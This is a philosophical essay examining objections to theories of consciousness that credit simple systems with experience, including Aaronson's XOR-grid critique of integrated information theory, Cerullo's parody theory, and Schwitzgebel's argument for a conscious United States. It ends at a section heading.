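### Integrated information and the grid of logic gates

Integrated information theory is the most precisely specified of the leading theories, and critics have tested it in the most detail. The computer scientist Aaronson argues in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* that phi, the theory's measure of consciousness, can be enormous in systems that do almost nothing.

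Several definitions of phi exist. Aaronson works with a simplified one:

1. Describe the system as n parts, each in one of a fixed number of states, together with a rule that gives every part's next state.
2. Divide the parts into two groups, A and B. Hold B at its actual state, set A at random, and measure in bits how uncertain this makes B's next state. This is the effect of A on B.
3. Measure the effect of B on A in the same way and add the two figures.
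4. Do this for every possible division, and divide each total by the number of parts in the smaller group.
5. Find the division that gives the lowest result. Phi is the total for that division, before dividing by the size of the group.

If phi is large, the system cannot be split anywhere without losing a lot of information. Dividing by the size of the smaller group is necessary because splitting off a single part would otherwise tend to give a low total only because one part cannot carry much information.

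Suppose the cistern has two parts, water that is low or high and a valve that is open or shut. The valve will next be open if the water is low and shut if it is high. The water will next be high if it is already high or if the valve is open. The system can be divided in only one way, into the water and the valve. While the cistern is filling, the water is low and the valve is open. Randomising the water makes the valve equally likely to be open or shut next, which is one bit, and randomising the valve does the same for the water, so phi is 2 bits. Once the cistern is full, the valve makes no difference to the water's next state, and phi drops to 1 bit. The official calculation is more elaborate and might give different figures.

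Aaronson says it would be fine if the theory made simple systems slightly conscious, as long as phi was large only in systems that seem conscious. His counterexamples are meant to show that phi can also be large in systems that don't seem conscious.

In the first of them, a machine takes a list of n numbers, treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial, and evaluates the polynomial at n points. The arithmetic is modulo a large prime p, so the results stay between 0 and p − 1. This amounts to multiplying the list by a table of numbers called a Vandermonde matrix. Each block of this matrix passes on as much information as a block of its size can, so however one divides the system into two groups, each group affects the other as strongly as possible.

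Every division then gives the same result at the fourth step, so the fifth step can't single one out. Aaronson fixes this by using only the first half of the matrix's rows and repeating each of them. The system becomes less integrated, but its phi is now well defined, at (n/2) log₂ p, which is half the information it contains. Aaronson sees the need for this trick as a sign that the definition is fragile. If n is about 100 trillion, which he thinks existing computers could manage, phi exceeds any plausible upper limit for a human brain. Yet the machine only evaluates polynomials, with the same mathematics that CD and DVD players use to correct errors.

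One might object that this describes a calculation, and that phi might be much lower for the logic gates of a real machine, each of which connects to only a few others. Aaronson replies that sparse wiring can also integrate information very well. In an expander graph, any group of gates on one side connects to a larger group on the other, until the other side has no more gates to reach, even if each gate has only three wires. Any cut that divides such a network into two large pieces therefore severs a great many wires.

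The gates in Aaronson's example are XOR gates. A two-input XOR gate outputs 1 if its inputs differ and 0 if they are the same, so changing either input always changes the output. In an AND gate, by contrast, when one input is 0, the other makes no difference. Because XOR gates never block an input in this way, influence passes along every wire in the network. Aaronson does the full calculation only for the polynomial machine, but he says he is confident that someone could fill in the details for the sparse networks.

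Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi replied that even a simpler system, an ordinary square grid of XOR gates, would be conscious. A square of n gates has √n gates along each side, so cutting it down the middle severs about √n connections, and phi is also about √n. A million gates would have a phi of roughly a thousand bits in a square but only a few bits in a single row, because cutting a row in half severs just one connection. The square grid produces less phi per gate than an expander graph, but its phi has no upper limit, so adding enough gates would exceed the phi of any given brain.

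The grid doesn't even have to be active. *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory* (Pruss, 2024) describes a grid in which every gate always outputs 0. Its phi is still proportional to √n, because phi depends on what would happen if some of the gates were in other states. Proponents of the theory do not regard this as an accident. They also predict that silent neurons in a brain can contribute to experience as long as their connections work, and according to Albantakis, researchers are testing that prediction.

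Aaronson answers two further objections. The first is that the polynomial machine seems to lack feedback, because it turns an input into an output and stops. He replies that one can feed the output back in and repeat the process indefinitely. The second is that large expander graphs are hard to build, because it is hard to fit all their wires into space. He replies that brains face the same problem, since much of their volume is white matter connecting parts of the grey matter, so if lack of space limits phi in machines, it also limits phi in brains.

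This result does more damage to integrated information theory than the small networks do to other theories. A recurrent processing theorist who accepts that two neurons are conscious can add that their experience must be extremely faint. An integrated information theorist cannot say the same of the grid, because phi is supposed to measure the amount of consciousness, so a big enough grid would be more conscious than any person. Aaronson concludes that a high phi might be necessary for consciousness but cannot be sufficient.

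### A rival theory with the same evidence

Defenders of integrated information theory can answer that it explains why people who lose the cerebellum remain conscious, and why cutting the fibres between the hemispheres seems to produce two separate streams of experience. If the theory gets these cases right, perhaps we should trust what it implies about grids.

Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, responds by inventing a theory. Circular Coordinated Message Theory identifies consciousness with information that travels in loops. Its measure, Omicron, is the amount of circulation in the whole system minus the amount in its parts when the system is divided at its weakest point. Cerullo justifies the theory with a thought experiment modelled on one of Tononi's, in which a photodiode and a person both face a dark room. The photodiode passes its signal on in one direction, while the person's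 brain circulates it between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. This difference is supposed to explain why only the person is conscious.

Cerullo does not believe this theory, but it makes the right predictions. Little information circulates in the modular cerebellum, so its Omicron is low. Each hemisphere has many loops of its own, so after the operation there are two systems with a high Omicron. Cerullo argues that if an invented theory can explain the same facts, those facts give little support to phi in particular.

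The parody works only in part. Omicron has no exact definition, and it resembles phi so closely that we would expect the two to agree about most brains and to share most of their successes. Even so, the evidence from the cerebellum and from divided brains supports a whole family of measures, which may disagree about the grid of XOR gates. That evidence gives us no way to choose between them when a system is nothing like a brain.

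Cerullo is also unconvinced by Tononi's argument from introspection. In the original thought experiment, the photodiode rules out only light when it registers darkness. A person who sees darkness also rules out blue elephants and everything else they might have seen. Tononi concludes that experience consists in ruling out many alternatives in an integrated way. Cerullo accepts that brains distinguish among a great many states, but thinks they do so simply because they represent the world, and does not share the intuition that making these distinctions generates consciousness.

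He suggests that the theory may be about a hypothetical kind of experience without cognition, which he calls protoconsciousness, rather than the experience that comes with awareness, memory and planning. A grid might have protoconsciousness without having anything like a human point of view, so Tononi and Aaronson could both be right about it. This answers the objection about the grid, but phi could then no longer be used as Tononi wanted. If doctors found a high phi in an unresponsive patient, they would not know whether the patient was in pain or had only protoconsciousness.

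### When the test misses its target

The test counts against a theory only if the minimal system meets the condition the theorist actually proposed. A critic can easily build a system that doesn't, and several of the examples above may have this problem.

Grossberg claims that all conscious states are resonant, but not that all resonant states are conscious, as Herzog and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The network of seven neurons is therefore not a counterexample to his claim. It shows only that resonance alone would be a poor sufficient condition for consciousness.

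The thermostat is a weak objection to Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë's sensorimotor theory for a similar reason. Doerig and colleagues explain that, on this theory, feeling a sponge's softness involves being mentally poised to confirm that it will squash when pressed. O'Regan and Noë also require attention and planning, so a driver on a familiar road becomes conscious of a traffic sign only when the route needs thought. A thermostat has a loop between sensing and acting, but it is not poised to confirm anything and does not plan. Doerig and colleagues say that the theory's loops appear too complex for the small network argument, and that the thermostat is a problem only if one defines them as simple processing loops.

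The small workspace network may also leave something out. Albantakis points out that when Dehaene and colleagues published a simple neural model of a workspace in 1998, they said it was not meant as an exhaustive description of a conscious workspace. A critic who builds something even simpler can't reasonably claim to have included everything. To that extent, SelfAwarePatterns is right to complain that such critics attack a straw man. But Albantakis also observes that the workspace theorists have not said which features are missing, and until they do, nobody can build a better example.

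Doerig and colleagues acknowledge the risk. They say they are examining common styles of argument, not the latest version of every theory, and that other interpretations could change their verdicts. That is reasonable for a survey of 13 theories, but it means anyone who wants to use one of their networks against a particular theorist has to check it against what the theorist wrote.

Pruss (2024), in *A very simple counterexample to Integrated Information Theory?*, considers two components that do nothing but exchange states. Each one's next state depends entirely on the other, so if each has N possible states, phi is 2 log₂ N on Aaronson's simplified definition. Two hard drives that endlessly swap their contents would have a very high phi, even if both held the same data and nothing ever changed. They are even less likely to be conscious than the grid. But Pruss warns that a small change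 to the definition would remove the problem, such as taking the lowest phi across all the ways of describing each component as a collection of two-state parts. He adds that the official theory may already contain such a change, so until someone checks, the hard drives are a counterexample only to the simplified definition.

Aaronson's grid is a less disputed example. Tononi complained that Aaronson had not used the current version of phi, but agreed that the grid scores highly and that the theory implies it is conscious. Once the person who proposed a theory accepts that a system qualifies, critics and defenders can stop arguing about whether it does.

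Critics sometimes overlook the full theory's condition that a system is conscious only if no overlapping system has more integrated information (phi). Two connected neurons on their own meet this condition, but the same two neurons inside an awake person's cortex do not, because they belong to a larger system with higher phi. The theory therefore implies that an isolated pair of neurons has experience, as its proponents accept, but not that every pair in a person's head has a separate experience.

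If a theory is vague, a critic may be unable to build a definite system that satisfies it. Albantakis says that no formal definition of a global workspace yet lets researchers decide whether an arbitrary physical system has one. The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum have tried to help by designing a deliberately minimal workspace, the Conscious Turing Machine, which they present as a simple model of a conscious system. It broadcasts information in an inner language called Brainish, which they regard as a key component of the feeling of consciousness. They have not yet worked out the details of Brainish, so even this design is incomplete.

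## Deciding whether a promiscuous verdict counts against the theory

Tononi accepts that a large grid of XOR gates is conscious, while Aaronson treats the same result as a refutation of Tononi's theory. Panpsychism also conflicts with common sense, and *Panpsychism, intuitions, and the great chain of being* (2019) considers responses that range from rejecting the theory completely to dismissing the intuition completely. The right response depends on why a strange verdict should count against a theory. Critics have given several reasons, some much better than others.

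### Agreement with what people already believe

In *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument*, Shevlin gives one reason to count a promiscuous verdict against a theory, drawing on Lewis. On this view, people already have a good implicit grasp of consciousness, and a theory should organise their beliefs about which things are conscious so that it can handle borderline cases better than unaided judgement. A theory that counts a robot built in a weekend as conscious does this badly. Shevlin admits that this view of what theories are for is contentious, and he sees no clear reason why a theory of consciousness should always give intuitive results.

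Even if he is right about the job, the verdict counts against the theory without refuting it. A theory that makes sense of a hundred beliefs and overturns one may still be the best available. A verdict that toilets or simple robots are conscious counts heavily against a theory, because almost everyone is sure they aren't.

It is less clear that a theory of consciousness should aim to organise our beliefs. In a comment on Aaronson's first post, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes a theory that matches our intuitions about which systems are conscious from a theory that is correct, and says that the correct one matters more. If cisterns do have faint experiences, a theory that agreed with everyone that they have none would be wrong, and the agreement would not count in its favour.

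Another commenter, Alex Mennen, proposes as a compromise that the theory should predict what people would say about a system if they understood it in detail and had thought hard about what they mean by consciousness. This doesn't settle the case of the grid, because Tononi and Aaronson both understand it in detail and have thought hard about the question, and they still disagree.

### Clear cases as data

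Aaronson calls the task of saying which physical systems are conscious the Pretty-Hard Problem. He counts a promiscuous verdict against a theory because nobody can detect consciousness in other systems by experiment, so he thinks that agreement with common sense about clear cases is "basically the only test available to us". He is sure that people are conscious except when anaesthetised, and that rocks, walls and Microsoft Word are not. A theory would be useful for hard cases such as fetuses, coma patients and fish, but he sees no reason to consult it about them if it gets the clear cases wrong.

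Tononi replies that a theory should fit the facts even if it offends common sense, since people once found it obvious that the Sun orbits the Earth. Aaronson answers by imagining a new definition of temperature that makes boiling water colder than ice. Nobody would call this a discovery, because part of what people mean by heat is whatever boiling water has more of than ice. Physicists did end up with an unintuitive definition of heat, in terms of the motion of molecules, but it still made boiling water hotter than ice. Aaronson thinks that a theory that counts error-correcting codes as conscious is likewise no longer about consciousness.

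A reader named Adam found a weakness in this comparison. People can feel heat in all sorts of objects, but each person directly perceives consciousness in only one system. Someone who has only ever felt heat in an electric kettle might notice that it gets hot when it is plugged in and switched on, and conclude that a frying pan can never be hot because it has no cord or switch. Their reasoning would work for other kettles, but they would be wrong about the pan.

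Aaronson agreed with Adam, and replied that heat should be compared to the observable signs of consciousness, such as intelligence, which are what the Pretty-Hard Problem concerns. This preserves the comparison but weakens the objection to Tononi, who doesn't claim that the grid is intelligent and denies that experience requires intelligence. Testing for consciousness by looking for signs of intelligence therefore assumes the point in dispute.

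Aaronson is still right that a theory can't discard every clear case. If it implied that people who are awake and in pain feel nothing, it would no longer be a theory of experience. But examples from human life are enough to establish what "experience" means, as they were in Schwitzgebel's definition, and none of those examples involved toilets. So the belief that toilets feel nothing could be false without changing the word's meaning.

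Aaronson also asked what could ever convince him that a bag of potato chips is conscious in the sense he had always meant. Another reader, Peli Grietzer, suggested imagining a simple theory from which we could derive the neural activity that goes with smelling roses. If recordings from people smelling roses confirmed the derivation, and the theory also implied that bags of chips have experiences, we would have some reason to believe that they do.

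Pautz (2019), in *What is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness?*, takes a similar view. Some of the best theories in physics make strange predictions, so strange verdicts about other systems might be acceptable in a theory that fits the human data and is more elegant than its rivals. But this defence requires evidence for the theory. Pautz notes that one measure of brain activity correlates with consciousness and that its developers link it to phi, but other researchers deny a direct relation. He adds that one can therefore question whether there is yet any reason to believe integrated information theory.

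### Tononi's case for the conscious grid

Tononi does offer reasons to believe it. He starts with the properties he thinks every experience has and turns them into five postulates about physical systems. A conscious system must have causal power over itself and consist of parts with causal power of their own. Its causal structure must also be specific, unified and the only one over the same parts and period. Phi is meant to measure how far a system meets these requirements.

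Aaronson replies that he is less sure of any of the postulates than he is that his toaster is unconscious. If the postulates imply that the grid is conscious, someone who is more confident that the grid is unconscious than that the postulates are true should doubt the postulates. He also can't see how they lead to phi in particular. For example, he asks why the definition considers dividing a system into two parts but not three. He adds that if the postulates determined phi, its definition should not have changed between versions of the theory. This last point is weak, because theorists may need several attempts to work out what their premises imply.

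Tononi also appeals to the cerebellum, arguing that its modular wiring explains why people remain conscious without it. Aaronson asks how Tononi knows that the cerebellum is unconscious, since it might have rich experiences that never reach the rest of the brain. If Tononi can dismiss this idea as implausible, Aaronson can dismiss the conscious grid on the same grounds. Aaronson says he would attribute consciousness to the cerebellum far sooner than to the grid.

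A reader named Matt defended Tononi by arguing that the theory is supposed to identify the boundaries of a conscious system, so one can test it by asking whether the cerebellum contributes to the experiences people report, whatever else may go on inside it. Aaronson replied that low phi in the cerebellum supports the theory only if we can infer that nothing there is conscious. Matt seems right that this is a real test, since a theory that placed the cerebellum inside the reporting system would have failed it. But passing it shows only that the theory draws this boundary correctly, not that systems with low phi lack experience or that systems with high phi have it.

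Tononi's remaining argument starts from the experience of staring at a blank wall. This seemingly empty experience includes many locations, each to the left or right of others, above or below them, and nearer or farther away. Tononi argues that something physical must have causal relations that match this structure, and that a two-dimensional grid has them whether its elements are on or off. Aaronson first replied that seeing a wall may feel like something even if being a wall does not. In a later post, *Integrated Information Theory*, he apologised for seeming to suggest that Tononi had confused the two.

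His other reply is better. The points along a rope also have an order and distances between them, and a person looking at a rope is aware of both. But a single row of gates has a tiny phi, so according to the theory it has almost no consciousness. So the structure of what people see does not explain why a grid should have rich experience and a row should not. A reader named Will suggested that many brain areas associated with consciousness are laid out roughly like grids, and that there may be no comparable evidence for rows. That would give Tononi a reason to treat the two differently, though Will admitted it isn't a great argument.

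### Loops inside the brain

One objection to promiscuous theories doesn't depend on whether anyone thinks toilets or grids are conscious. When a person stands up, their blood pressure tends to fall. Sensors in the arteries detect the change, and the brainstem speeds up the heart and narrows blood vessels until the pressure recovers. This process meets the same four conditions as the cistern, yet people do not feel their blood pressure from moment to moment.

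A theory of consciousness should at least separate a person's conscious processes from their unconscious ones. If feedback towards a target were enough for experience, controlling blood pressure would be as good a candidate as seeing a face. People's reports suggest that only seeing the face is conscious, and reports from healthy adults are the main evidence for theories of consciousness. The theory therefore needs a stricter condition to get humans right, and that condition may also exclude simple feedback devices such as a toilet cistern.

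In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers explores the idea that all information has experience associated with it. He grants that most of the information in a brain seems to be unconscious, but considers the reply that it is conscious for someone else. The system that corresponds to a person may be the one that makes information available for control and report, and other systems in the same brain may have their own experiences. The person would have no more access to these than to a stranger's.

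Reports can't refute this reply, because the extra subjects never report anything. But Chalmers is uneasy about how many there would be. The causal pathways in a brain can be traced in many slightly different ways, and each might count as a different body of information with its own experience. A person's head could then contain several other subjects similar to that person. Chalmers finds this more counterintuitive than a conscious thermostat, and suggests that a further restriction may apply. Perhaps information must be amplified so that it makes a large difference to what happens next, or only certain kinds of causation count.

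The reply also leaves the original question unanswered. If every loop is conscious, the theorist still has to explain why sights and pains belong to the person who talks about them and the control of blood pressure does not. Albantakis finds a similar gap in global workspace theory, which has no principle for deciding whether a smaller workspace inside a larger one is conscious in its own right. In integrated information theory, only the system with the most phi among overlapping systems counts, so the theory handles loops inside the brain better than a simple feedback theory does, even though it does badly on the grid.

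### What people would owe a conscious cistern

Shevlin also raises a moral problem. He calls consciousness a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Most people can accept that a simple robot learns or remembers. If told it is conscious, many will conclude that it has some moral status, which is harder to accept of a robot built in a weekend. The owner of a conscious cistern might likewise have moral obligations to it.

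The moral burden of treating the cistern as conscious is a poor reason to think that it feels nothing. If a theory implied that cooks have inconvenient duties to crabs, the inconvenience would not be evidence against the theory. Such a burden does give people a reason to want strong evidence before they act on a theory, and it may explain some of their reluctance to believe it.

A promiscuous verdict may also be less of a problem for the theory than it seems. In the comments on Aaronson's second post, a reader named Sid K asked whether Tononi would rather see a grid of XOR gates destroyed or a living human cerebellum. Will replied that, according to Tononi, the grid would experience only two-dimensional space. It could not feel pain, so anyone who agrees with Jeremy Bentham that what matters is whether a being can suffer need not worry about it. Sid K objected that calling the grid conscious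 then makes no difference to how we should treat it or what we should expect it to do.

A claim can be true without making such a difference, so Will's answer seems good enough for the grid, but it doesn't cover every theory. If suffering were just a mismatch between a system's state and its target, a toilet would suffer whenever someone flushed it.

One remaining worry is that the theory counts a grid with more phi than any human brain as more conscious than a person. Pautz asks what "more conscious" means here. Experiences differ in intensity, in the complexity and precision of their contents, and in how much of them the subject can access for use in thought and action. Tononi says that a person staring at a blank wall can be highly conscious, so he does not seem to mean intensity or complexity. Precision and access both have an upper limit, while phi has none. Until the theory's supporters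 say what increases with phi, nobody can tell whether a huge grid would matter more than a person, and it is harder to say how absurd the verdict is.

### Where experience would stop

Chalmers argues that the supposedly absurd verdict that thermostats have experiences is quite reasonable. He describes a thermostat with three states, which lead to heating, cooling or no action, and asks whether each might come with its own experience, much simpler than seeing black, white or grey. He imagines something like a flash of experience, without any thought or sense of self.

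To make this seem less odd, he moves down a scale from humans through dogs and mice to lizards, fish and slugs. Each animal perceives fewer distinctions than the one before, and presumably has simpler experiences. He sees no reason for experience to vanish while an animal still perceives a good deal. He suggests that the simplest possible experience would naturally be found in a system with the simplest possible perception, such as a thermostat.

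Chalmers also argues that it would be strange if a system with n elements had no experience and one with n + 1 elements had some. The boundary between bald and not bald can be vague because "bald" is a vague word, but he finds it much less plausible that there could be no fact about whether a system is conscious. His second argument is that if experience is a fundamental property, we should expect to find it in simple systems, as we do with other fundamental properties. It would be odd for such a property to appear late in the history of the universe and only in a few complicated things.

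Chalmers then challenges critics to say what a thermostat lacks. He doesn't think the answer is life, since he has argued that a silicon copy of a brain could be conscious. He also rejects the argument that we understand thermostats completely and find no place in them for experience, because he expects the same to be true of brains once we understand them. *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, his reply to a philosopher who used small neural networks as models of consciousness, considers other candidates. Requiring the ability to report experiences would exclude cats and dogs, and dogs may also be unable to think about theirs. Complexity is not a sufficient answer by itself, because a theorist would have to explain why consciousness needs it, as we can for living things, which need it to adapt and reproduce.

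Chalmers says that none of this proves that thermostats have experiences. He allows that they may have only some unfamiliar ingredient of experience, much like the protoconsciousness that Cerullo proposed for the grid. Still, his argument makes it harder to dismiss the idea as crazy without saying why. But slugs differ from ordinary thermostats in more than their number of parts, including in their ability to learn. A theorist who could explain why experience requires learning would have a reason to deny that ordinary thermostats have it.

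Chalmers's choice of scale also favours his conclusion. He ranks systems by how many distinctions they perceive, and this is how a thermostat most resembles an animal. If he ranked them by how flexibly they learn, the scale would not include thermostats.

Panpsychists attribute consciousness to things even simpler than thermostats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism*, they hope to avoid both dualism's split between mind and matter and physicalism's difficulty in explaining how consciousness arises. Nautilus' *A Clash of Perspectives on Panpsychism* describes their view that consciousness diminishes through insects, plants and bacteria, and perhaps down to electrons, but never disappears. Someone who accepts this view will not reject a theory merely because it attributes experience to simple things.

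But panpsychism does not support every promiscuous theory. Even if each particle in a toilet has some experience, the toilet as a whole may have none, so panpsychism alone does not defend a theory that implies the whole toilet has experiences. Chalmers similarly thinks that a rock may contain systems with experiences, but that these are no more the rock's experiences than his own experiences are his office's. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, also allow that some very simple systems have a little experience, but deny that heaps of sand, groups of people or networks without feedback have any.

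If every principled theory has a minimal system, as Albantakis argues, then having one is not a fault. But it doesn't follow that the minimal system can be as simple as a toilet. For some theories, it might be closer in complexity to a bee.

She also describes a worry that applies to some theories more than others. If a small workspace and a human brain are both conscious because they broadcast information, workspace theorists need to explain why human experience is so much richer. Integrated information theory tries to answer such questions by deriving the character of an experience from the system's causal structure. A theorist who can say how a simple system's experience differs from ours has a better claim to be describing something real in both.

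### How far to trust the judgement

The intuition that a toilet feels nothing may be unreliable, even for someone who is certain of it. Tononi and Koch (2015) observe that people usually attribute consciousness to those who can say what they feel, or who look and behave roughly like themselves. Albantakis thinks intuitions link consciousness to intelligence, probably because the two seem to go together in living things. She cites simulations in which the integrated information of small artificial agents rose over generations as they evolved in complex environments. If integrated information theory is right, evolution could have produced consciousness and intelligence together, even though a machine can have one without the other. Chalmers suspects that some people deny that thermostats are conscious because they confuse experience with thought or self-consciousness, which he agrees thermostats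 lack.

If any of these explanations is correct, people might deny that a cistern was conscious even if it was. A calculation with invented numbers can illustrate how much this matters. Suppose we give a theory a 0.30 probability of being true. It implies that some simple system S is conscious, and its rivals, which share the remaining 0.70, imply that S is not. If S is not conscious, the probability that people judge it not conscious is 0.95.

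Suppose first that there is a 0.9 probability that people would make the same judgement even if S were conscious. To update the theory's credence, we multiply each credence by the probability of the judgement on that hypothesis. This gives 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27 for the theory and 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665 for its rivals. The theory's new credence is its share of the total, 0.27 / 0.935, or about 0.29, which is almost the same as the original 0.30.

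Now suppose people are good at recognising consciousness in systems like S, and would wrongly deny it with a probability of only 0.2. The theory's figure becomes 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06. The same judgement now counts heavily against the theory, lowering its credence from 0.30 to 0.06 / 0.725, or about 0.08.

| Probability that people would deny that S is conscious if it were | Theory's credence before | Theory's credence after |
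|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

The calculation depends on whether people would have judged differently if S had been conscious, not on how sure they feel. Collecting more examples may not help. If people judge every simple machine to be unconscious because it looks nothing like an animal, their judgements about ten machines are hardly better evidence than their judgement about one.

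The result also depends on what rival theories imply about S. If a rival also implies that S is conscious, the judgement lowers credence in both theories by the same proportion and gives no reason to prefer either. This could happen often. *Three Epistemic Problems for Any Universal Theory of Consciousness* (2025) argues that a wide range of theories will remain plausible for the foreseeable future, partly because researchers rely on introspection to know about consciousness at all.

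Nobody can measure how often people would fail to recognise a conscious cistern, because that would require cisterns already known to be conscious. The evidence is better for processes inside the brain. If the control of blood pressure were part of a person's ordinary experience, they would probably notice and be able to say so. Their denial is therefore strong evidence against a theory that places it within their experience. If the theorist instead assigns the experience to a separate subject that cannot speak, the person would deny feeling it whether or not that subject existed, so the denial is not evidence either way.

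## Testing for arbitrariness: ask why the line falls where it does

A theorist who rejects a promiscuous verdict usually has to add a clause to the theory's condition, so that the cistern or the grid no longer meets it. The test for arbitrariness asks what reason there is for that clause, and for the clauses that were there already. A critic can run it in four steps:

1. Write the condition as a list of clauses.
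2. Change one clause slightly and leave the others alone.
3. Ask whether the theory gives a reason why experience should come or go with that change.
4. Do the same for every other clause, and then ask why the clauses belong together.

A proper reason for adding a clause to a theory of consciousness comes from the theory's account of what experience is, or from evidence that experience comes and goes with the feature the clause specifies. If the only reason is that toilets would otherwise count as conscious, we know why a theorist wants the clause, but not why that feature should make a difference to experience.

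Suppose a theory requires a loop in which neuron A excites neuron B, and B excites A again. A critic unrolls the loop by having B excite a third neuron instead, which is exactly like A and does what A would have done next. The same activity occurs in the same order, but no signal returns to the cell it came from, and the critic asks why that should matter. Herzog and colleagues cite experiments in which suppressing recurrent processing eliminated consciousness, but those experiments compare brains with and without feedback, not loops with their unrolled copies. Integrated information theory (IIT) does give a reason, though one can reject it. According to IIT, experience exists for the system that has it, so the system must act on itself, and in the unrolled chain nothing acts back on A.

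IIT also has a reason for measuring phi at a system's weakest point. Suppose two busy networks have no connection between them. A cut between them loses nothing, so together they have a phi of zero. If phi were instead the average loss over all possible cuts, the pair would score above zero, because most cuts go through one network or the other. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022), the theory's current statement, gives grounds for rejecting the average. Every experience is unitary, in that nobody experiences the left side of a room separately from the right, and the pair of networks is not unified in any comparable sense.

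### Four kinds of arbitrary condition

Conditions that fail this test tend to contain an unexplained threshold, an unexplained restriction to one kind of thing, a combination of requirements with no common rationale, or an exclusion clause.

A minimum number of neurons is a bare threshold. If the minimum is a million, a brain with exactly a million neurons loses all experience when one cell dies, even though it works almost as before. Mice have fewer than 100 million neurons, as Schwitzgebel notes in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014), so anyone who thinks mice are conscious needs a minimum below 100 million. But choosing a number for that reason only makes it fit a judgment already made about mice. The size of the smallest network that has ever supported a report of experience would be no better as a minimum, since somebody might build a smaller one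 next year. Some thresholds do have a reason. For example, a workspace needs at least two receivers, because sending a signal to one receiver isn't broadcasting it.

Higher-order theory also depends on a number, because it requires two levels of representation. A first-order state represents the world, a second-order state represents the first, and a third-order state would represent the second. If a theorist required three levels, a critic could ask why another layer of the same relation should bring experience when the previous layer did not. Stopping at two has a rationale, because on this theory a state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in it, which takes only two levels.

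A critic can then ask why the represented state must be inside the head. If representing a visual state makes that state conscious, why doesn't representing a rock make the rock conscious? Drawing the line at the skull seems unjustified, but higher-order theorists can reply that they draw it around the subject, wherever the subject ends, and that a rock is not a state of the person who sees it. The question would be harder to answer if "representing" meant only varying reliably with something, since neurons vary reliably with rocks too, but higher-order theorists require more than that.

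The most familiar restriction of kind is that only systems made of neurons can be conscious. Schwitzgebel calls this neurochauvinism, and observes that its best-known sympathisers don't quite hold it. John Searle thinks that no arrangement of beer cans, wire and windmills could have experiences, but he allows that something other than neurons might if it duplicated the brain's causal powers, which he does not specify. To test the restriction, we can imagine replacing electrochemical nerves with fibres that carry light and ask what has been lost. A theorist who can name a feature of neurons that light fibres lack, and connect it with experience, has a reason for the restriction. Theories that require life are a special case, discussed in a later section. The same question applies to a theory that locates consciousness in one circuit, such as the loop between the thalamus and the cortex. If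 the circuit matters because it is a hub of connections, other hubs should count too.

A conjunction can be arbitrary even when each part of it sounds sensible. Suppose a theory requires a workspace, a body that keeps itself stable, and the ability to reproduce. The theorist might defend the workspace by citing experiments on reports, and the stable body by arguing that feelings track its needs, but reproduction has no such defence. Schwitzgebel imagines people who extend their lives enormously and stop having children, and asks whether they would cease to be conscious. Even after dropping reproduction, the theorist still has to explain why a system with only a workspace, or only a stable body, has no experience at all. The number of weaker versions to reject grows quickly as clauses are added. A condition with four clauses has 14 versions that keep some clauses and drop others, and the theorist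 needs grounds for rejecting all of them.

An exclusion clause denies consciousness to some systems that meet the rest of a theory's condition, as in "any system that does M is conscious, except when ...". The most discussed examples rule out one conscious being containing another, and the strongest case for such a clause concerns a country.

### The case for a conscious United States

Materialists think that people have experiences because their matter is organised in the right way. Schwitzgebel argues that if materialists are right, the United States probably has its own stream of experience, in addition to those of its citizens. His method resembles the test for arbitrariness. He starts with creatures that almost any materialist would call conscious and changes one feature at a time, asking at each step whether there is a reason for experience to stop.

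Schwitzgebel's Sirian supersquids are as clever as people, but most of their brain is in their thousand tentacles, and their nerves carry light. They can detach the tentacles and send them to hunt while all the parts keep communicating and think as one. They write philosophy about their own experiences. Schwitzgebel thinks that denying they are conscious because their parts do not touch is a prejudice, which he calls contiguism.

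The Antarean antheads look like woolly mammoths and are excellent company, though they think about ten times more slowly than humans. Their heads and humps contain ten million insects, whose interactions do what neurons do in people. The antheads love Shakespeare, though no single insect knows anything about him. If antheads are conscious, a conscious being can consist of separate animals. Since rabbits are conscious, a being made this way would not need to be clever to be conscious.

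The United States is also a scattered thing made of animals. Schwitzgebel estimates that a brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 10³ connections each, for a total of 10¹⁴. The country has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with some 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in an eye. If one part in 300 of what stimulates those cells counts as information from other people, the country also has 10¹⁴ connections. The estimate is very generous, since it can count light from a painted wall as information from the painter. Schwitzgebel grants that the amount of information isn't enough, since an enormous computer download would not be conscious. He adds that the country pursues goals and monitors itself. Its army goes around mountains, its census counts its own members, and its State Department announces its position on foreign affairs. He doubts that a rabbit's brain is clearly more sophisticated than all this.

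A materialist who finds the conclusion absurd can look for a condition that excludes the country. Andy Clark has argued that human consciousness depends on fast, high-bandwidth synchrony among neurons, which people linked by speech and video lack. Clark may have meant this to apply only to humans and similar animals. Schwitzgebel objects to making synchrony a requirement for all consciousness. He imagines planet-sized aliens whose internal signals take hours to arrive but who otherwise resemble us, and he sees no principled reason to deny them experience.

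Fred Dretske suggested to Schwitzgebel that a conscious being's representations must not depend on the conscious states of others. This explains why using a column of mercury as a thermometer doesn't make the mercury conscious. But Americans are parts of the United States, not outside users of it, so Schwitzgebel thinks the requirement may not rule out a conscious United States. Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that the country's abilities come mostly from the abilities of individual people and only slightly from the relations between them. Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit's ability to spot a snake may likewise come largely from its visual system, which then passes the result to the rest of the animal.

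These replies are effective against each clause when it is treated as a universal law. They do less to show that the United States has everything a rabbit has, and Schwitzgebel does not claim certainty. He says he may have given materialists a reason to believe the United States is conscious, a challenge to find a plausible criterion that excludes it, or a reason to be wary of universal theories of mind.

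### Rules against minds within minds

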